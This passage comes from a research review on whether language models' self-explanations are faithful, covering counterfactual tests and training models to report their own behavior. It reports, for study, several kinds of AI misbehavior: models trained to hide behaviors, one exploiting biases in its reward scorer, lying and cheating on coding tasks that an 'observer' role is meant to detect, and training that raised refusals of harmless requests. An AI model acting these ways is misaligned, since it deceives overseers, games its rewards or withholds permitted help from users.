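Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B to check whether its decision boundary moved with the wording, which would make the boundary impossible for the model to report. The model's decisions varied only near the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

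A model can fail this demanding test and still give useful explanations. The lottery model might correctly describe itself as risk-seeking but be unable to predict whether it would still take the coin flip if the certain payment rose from $40 to $55. But a patient deciding how much to lower his blood pressure needs the explanation to give the right number. If he reaches the reading it gave and the model still classifies him as high-risk, the explanation has misled him.

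### Ratings that follow a tool's description

Models also describe their states while they work, with remarks such as "I'm stuck." *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports depend on the task or on the language around it. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their distress from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and restoring a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that it had worked.

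After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task remained impossible. Claude's rating fell by 1.48 points after it used this tool but did not fall after it used a neutral tool that checked the system's status. The tool's description produced the full effect even without the message. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress on the task, Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell, while Claude stopped using the tool.

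According to Szeider, the models may have written whatever fitted a story about relief, or the description may have changed an internal state that they then reported accurately, as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. The experiment can't distinguish these interpretations because any change to a model's input also changes its activations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to change a relevant internal state directly, as in concept injection, and check whether the rating changed accordingly.

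Under either interpretation, a lower rating doesn't mean that the task is going better. The experiment is less informative about explanations of decisions, because it collected ratings of a state, not reasons. But it shows that the wording of a prompt can change a report even when the facts the user cares about stay the same.

### Whether the tests suit self-explanations

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual measures of faithfulness rely on assumptions that don't hold for language models. One is that each part of the input contributes independently. If a model responds to a combination of age and cholesterol, a researcher may learn little about the role of one by removing the other. They also warn that artificial inputs may make a model behave abnormally, for example by refusing to answer.

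*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids much of this by using real records that can differ in two features at once. It also measures how much the models' inconsistency limits the gain. A predictor that always gave a model's most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations' actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so inconsistency accounts for only about a third of the shortfall from 100% for Qwen and about a seventh for Gemma.

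Another of their objections, that asking a model for an explanation can change its decision, is harder to answer. In experiments, the request altered models' accuracy. The models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave explanations along with their decisions, and sometimes wrote the explanation first. The results may therefore describe how the models decide when they have to give reasons, which could differ from how they decide when a company runs them on thousands of applications without asking for reasons. Researchers could check this by collecting the decisions about the second case without requesting an explanation.

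Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people act well, as well as by whether they are faithful. A doctor can check the evidence a model cites for a diagnosis, and good evidence is useful to her even if it played no part in the model's decision. But if she wants to predict the model's diagnosis of her next patient, she needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what the model's decisions depend on. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon."

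## Experiments training models to report their own behavior

Ordinary training doesn't compare a model's reports about itself with its behavior. Researchers can do this by measuring the behavior, turning the measurements into questions with known answers, and training the model on those questions. Such training usually makes the reports much more accurate. This may be because the model learned to base its reports on whatever drives its behavior, or only because it learned facts about itself that any other model could have learned from the same examples.

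### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* described an early version of this training in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. In a typical question, the model had to give the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" without writing the continuation first. If it would have written "Fuji," the right answer was "u."

After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 48.5% of such questions about itself, on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. GPT-4o, a more capable model trained on the same facts about Llama, got 31.8%. GPT-4o also scored higher on questions about itself (49.4%) than Llama did on questions about GPT-4o (36.6%).

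Binder and colleagues then trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 answers written by Claude, without asking it anything about itself. This also changed how it answered other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time.

They suggest that the model simulates itself, working out "Fuji" internally and then taking the second letter. This would explain why the training failed for longer outputs. Models did no better than always giving the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a movie review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether pressure from a user would change their own answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5%.

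A model's advantage in predicting its own behavior on simple tasks may come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites evidence that models predict similar models better, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this effect would produce. Llama and GPT-4o are very different, so a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior almost as well as Llama did. A model can also predict its answer without explaining it. For example, the lottery model could correctly predict that it will choose option B without identifying what about B leads to that choice.

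### Explanations that follow current behavior

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict how an answer would change if part of the prompt were missing, which is closer to an explanation. Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B and had four steps.

1. They ran the original model on exam questions with and without a hint. Suppose it answers A when the prompt contains "Hint: A" and B when it doesn't.
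2. They wrote the explanation that fits these results, which is that the response would change to B without the hint.
3. They trained the model to give this explanation, while penalizing any change in its exam answers.
4. They ran the trained model on new questions, again with and without hints, and checked whether its explanations fitted its own current answers or those of the original model.

The last step is needed because the penalty doesn't stop the model's answers from changing altogether. The trained model might now answer B with or without the hint, so that the explanation derived from the original model is no longer true of it. For one explanation and one exam answer, the quantity that training reduces is:

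loss = −log *p*(explanation) + *λ* · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the current answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

Every explanation in the training data described the original model's behavior. But when the trained model's behavior differed from the original's, its explanations usually matched its current behavior. They did so 79% of the time on whether a hint had affected its exam answer, 82% on whether an instruction had affected its moral verdict on a Reddit post, and 63% on whether the user's stated role had affected its refusal of a request. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

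Without the penalty, the effect reversed, and explanations fitted the original model better. About 86% of the model's exam answers, hinted and unhinted, still matched the original ones with the penalty, compared with only 54% without it. A likely reason for the reversal is that when the training explanations are mostly still true of the model, it can learn to produce them by reusing the computation that produces its answers. When too many of them are false, reusing that computation gives the wrong explanation too often. The earlier patching results fit this account, since the correlation between effects on answers and effects on explanations was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it.

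Guo and colleagues tested the idea by rewriting the explanations throughout training so that a fixed share fitted the model's current behavior and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right and collapsed at 60% or below. But agreement doesn't fully explain coupling. When they used explanations derived from a Llama model, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behavior best, although their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

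To check whether the trained model had simply become easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the trained model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time, while the trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. These two explainers are much more closely matched than Llama and GPT-4o because they began as the same network.

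The model could also explain behavior it had learned only from examples. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects, without explanations. It then correctly predicted how removing a hint would change its answer for 90.5% of these questions and 79.8% of new nonsense questions, while a model without the nonsense training did no better than chance. This is good evidence that explanation training can extend to implicitly learned behavior. However, the researchers always asked about the hint, so the model never had to find the cause itself.

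### One adapter for many models

*Introspection Adapters* asks a more open question, such as whether the model has any unusual habits. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behavior. One added errors when asked to fix spelling, another kept mentioning tidal pools, and another always chose the cheapest home.

Each copy consisted of the original weights plus its own small adapter. The researchers froze both and trained a single extra adapter, shared by all the copies, to make any copy it was attached to describe its own behavior. Because the copies share this adapter, it can't succeed by memorizing one description. Any difference between the tidal-pool answer and the cheapest-home answer must come from the copy it is attached to. In a further round of training, the researchers rewarded accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

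They tested the adapter on 56 models with hidden behaviors that other researchers had trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The agent had ten guesses and also questioned the models in ordinary ways, so the 59% doesn't measure how often the adapter's own reports were correct.

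The adapter worked better on larger models. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the rate of correct descriptions for new behaviors of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% in the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in the one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

One test model had learned to exploit 52 biases in the program that scored its replies. Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores, which was what the behaviors had in common. This may be partly because each of the adapter's training examples described only one behavior. The model resembles a participant in Reber's experiments who can name many legal letter pairs but not the grammar that produces them.

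The adapter may also respond mainly to what fine-tuning has changed. When the researchers added a hidden behavior after training the adapter, the model described it in 22% or 26% of its answers, depending on the behavior. When the original model had the behavior throughout the adapter's training, the rates were 8% and 10%. These lower rates are more relevant to a released model, because its skills were there from the start.

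### Reports of behavior the model doesn't have

*Introspection Adapters* acknowledges that its adapter often reports behaviors from its training set that the tested model lacks. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured this problem on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, one of which had no hidden behavior. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the right behavior.

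The adapter's success rate was 100% for a model that slipped French phrases into its English replies, and zero for one that switched entirely to French when a trigger appeared. Across all eight models, 59% of individual answers described a distinctive behavior that the model didn't have. For models where the adapter failed completely, at least 99% of answers did. The adapter produces confident descriptions whether or not it is working, so a reader can't tell from the report alone whether to trust it.

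Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training a separate adapter for each model. They first find a direction in the model's activations that represents what it learned:

*v* = average of [*h*(prompt from its fine-tuning data) − *h*(ordinary prompt)]

Here *h* is the list of activations just before the model begins its reply. They then train the adapter to move the activations toward *v* while the model answers questions about itself. This alone could make the French model answer in French, so another part of the training keeps it describing the behavior in English.

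The new method had some success with every model. It averaged 66%, compared with 39% for the shared adapter, and reduced the share of answers reporting a false behavior to 29%, which is still too high to rely on a single answer.

Some reports described behavior beyond the training data. One model, which had learned to slip poison into fish recipes and had also begun giving dangerous advice on other subjects, described itself as "adding a dash of danger to my replies." An AI judge counted these broader reports, but independent raters agreed with the judge on only about 30% of those it labeled broad.

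### Changing the explanation or the behavior

Pres and colleagues trained models directly on whether their explanations and behavior agreed. In one experiment, a model learned to produce flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. The training data stated the probability for half the coins. The model saw only flips of the rest, so it had to learn their probabilities implicitly.

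Their method, Self-CTRL, has the model state a coin's probability in one conversation and flip the coin in another, and rewards statements that fit the flips. If the model produces *k* heads in *n* flips and states a probability *p*, the score is:

*k* log *p* + (*n* − *k*) log(1 − *p*)

If seven of the model's ten flips are heads, a stated probability of 0.7 scores −6.1, while 0.5 scores −6.9 and 0.9 scores −7.6. The reward is therefore highest when the stated probability matches the share of heads in the model's own flips, and nobody has to supply the right answer.

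Before this training, the model had learned to flip the coins but could not say how biased they were. Pres and colleagues measured the fit between stated and actual probabilities with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the statements are less accurate than giving the average for every coin. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins used in the consistency training. For 10 others, which the model had only learned to flip, it rose from 0.24 to 0.64, about as high as for a model that had been told the probabilities of the 40 coins.

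Training for agreement can also change the behavior to fit the explanation. In a second experiment, a Llama model wrote rules for when it would refuse a request. Pres and colleagues rewarded agreement between the rules and the responses in three ways, by adjusting only the rules, only the responses, or both. They had another model write requests that Llama should refuse under the rule, and measured how much the rules helped an outsider predict Llama's refusals, using the normalized gain from the previous section.

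| What the training adjusted | Refused when the rule said it would | Gain in predicting refusals | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | −9% | 15% |
| Rules | 92% | 81% | Below 15% |
| Rules and responses | 91% | 66% | 3.5% |
| Responses | 62% | −29% | 0.5% |

Adjusting the responses made the model much safer, but also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 10%. Its rules did not become more useful for predicting what it would do. The Llama model that checked responses against rules during training could accept a vague rule as consistent with a response, even if an outsider reading the same rule would expect a different response.

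Vagueness is a general problem for this kind of training. Models tended to settle on the principle "be safe" for every situation, which is hard to contradict and tells a user almost nothing. A model could also be perfectly consistent by refusing everything and saying that it does. To counter this, Pres and colleagues required the rules to state what the model would and wouldn't write, and had several judges with different ethical views score the rules.

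Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that the two directions can help each other, since better-behaved models may be easier to explain. They also cite Africa and Mani's experiment, where consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users. Training a model's description to match its behavior, or the reverse, may change the wrong one if the description is wrong or the behavior is bad.

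For implicitly learned skills, the greater danger may be that the training makes the model lose the skill. Pres and colleagues warn that their method could discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words. A model trained to describe accurately how it adds might start carrying the 1 instead of learning to describe the two paths it already uses. Researchers therefore need to compare the model's behavior before and after training, as well as check that its explanations are right.

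The same ambiguity affects introspective coupling. When a trained model's explanation fits its current answer better than its original answer, the explanation may have changed to match the current answer, or training on explanations may have moved the answer closer to the explanation. The nonsense questions help distinguish these possibilities because the model learned its answers to them from separate examples, and its explanations then fitted those answers.

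### Behaviors that nobody planted

Most of these experiments use a hint or habit chosen by the researchers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behavior in models' responses to real user prompts. In their system, CHIVE, an AI agent flags something unexpected and then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted that a short computer function with two inputs named "max" and "min" would return numbers from 2 to 9, when the actual range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b," so the original names evidently caused the error.

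Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. They counted an edit as changing the behavior if it moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved the rate by 15 or less. Two Qwen models trained on these questions improved on new cases and on planted hints, which had not appeared in their training. They generalized more widely than models given earlier training of this kind.

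But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of privileged access after this training. A Llama model trained on the same questions about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and Qwen predicted Llama's as well as Llama did. This agrees with the result for user pressure in *Looking Inward*. Li and colleagues, however, found an advantage for hints with the same two models, and nobody has explained the difference.

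Training the models to name the cause without being offered one produced weaker and less consistent results. A user who asks "Why did you do that?" needs the model to identify the cause itself. Someone who already suspects the names "max" and "min" can test that by changing them and running the model again.

### The model's own knowledge or an instrument

A report produced by an added adapter may not be the model's own. The adapter could work like the thermometer in Song and colleagues' example, measuring something in the weights and outputting the result in the first person.

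*Introspection Adapters* argues that its adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of a full adapter's performance. Such a small adapter could hardly store descriptions of hundreds of behaviors, so most of the information must come from the model. But this doesn't show that the model could use the information before the adapter was added, and the researchers don't claim their adapter produces introspection in the strict sense.

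Kutsyk and Zieliński's method is closer to a measuring instrument, since they work out the direction that represents the behavior and train the adapter to bring it into the answer. Its reports can still be faithful, because they depend on what the model has learned. They applied the method to copies of the French model saved at five points in its training. Early on, when the model hardly responded to its trigger, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it had learned the behavior, more than half did, although the training data was the same throughout.

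Other experiments train the model to report without a separate tool for each behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, in which the model answers questions about what it just did as the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and can draw on the activations behind the assistant's replies. The researchers tested whether it could detect lies, cheating on coding tasks and similar misbehavior. Its score was the probability that it rated a random case of misbehavior as more suspicious than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5.

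The observer scored 0.907, while two other models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this gap as evidence of privileged access. However, a more capable outside model scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts without this training, so the observer's advantage over it was much smaller. The model scored lower, at 0.877, when it was trained to answer as "I" instead of as an observer describing "the assistant."

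Training can also produce correct reports that don't depend on the state they describe, a problem called causal bypassing. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found this problem when models learned to report simple internal signals through ordinary fine-tuning. Intervening on the model during training reduced it. This suggests that researchers who want reports to depend on the internal state should train for that directly, rather than hoping it will follow from accuracy.

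Whether we call a trained report the model's own knowledge affects what we can conclude from the report more than how faithful it is. If the lottery model describes its preference for risk only with an adapter attached, the developer can learn about that preference but has no reason to trust the model's reports without the adapter. She also needs to test the adapter on models whose behavior she knows, and to expect errors on unfamiliar kinds of behavior.

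A tool that accurately describes a model's activations may still not explain the model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three such tools and asked it to predict the effects of editing a prompt. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the resulting behavior. But when the researchers checked one tool on edits that changed the behavior, its output attributed the behavior to the feature in only 0.6% of cases.
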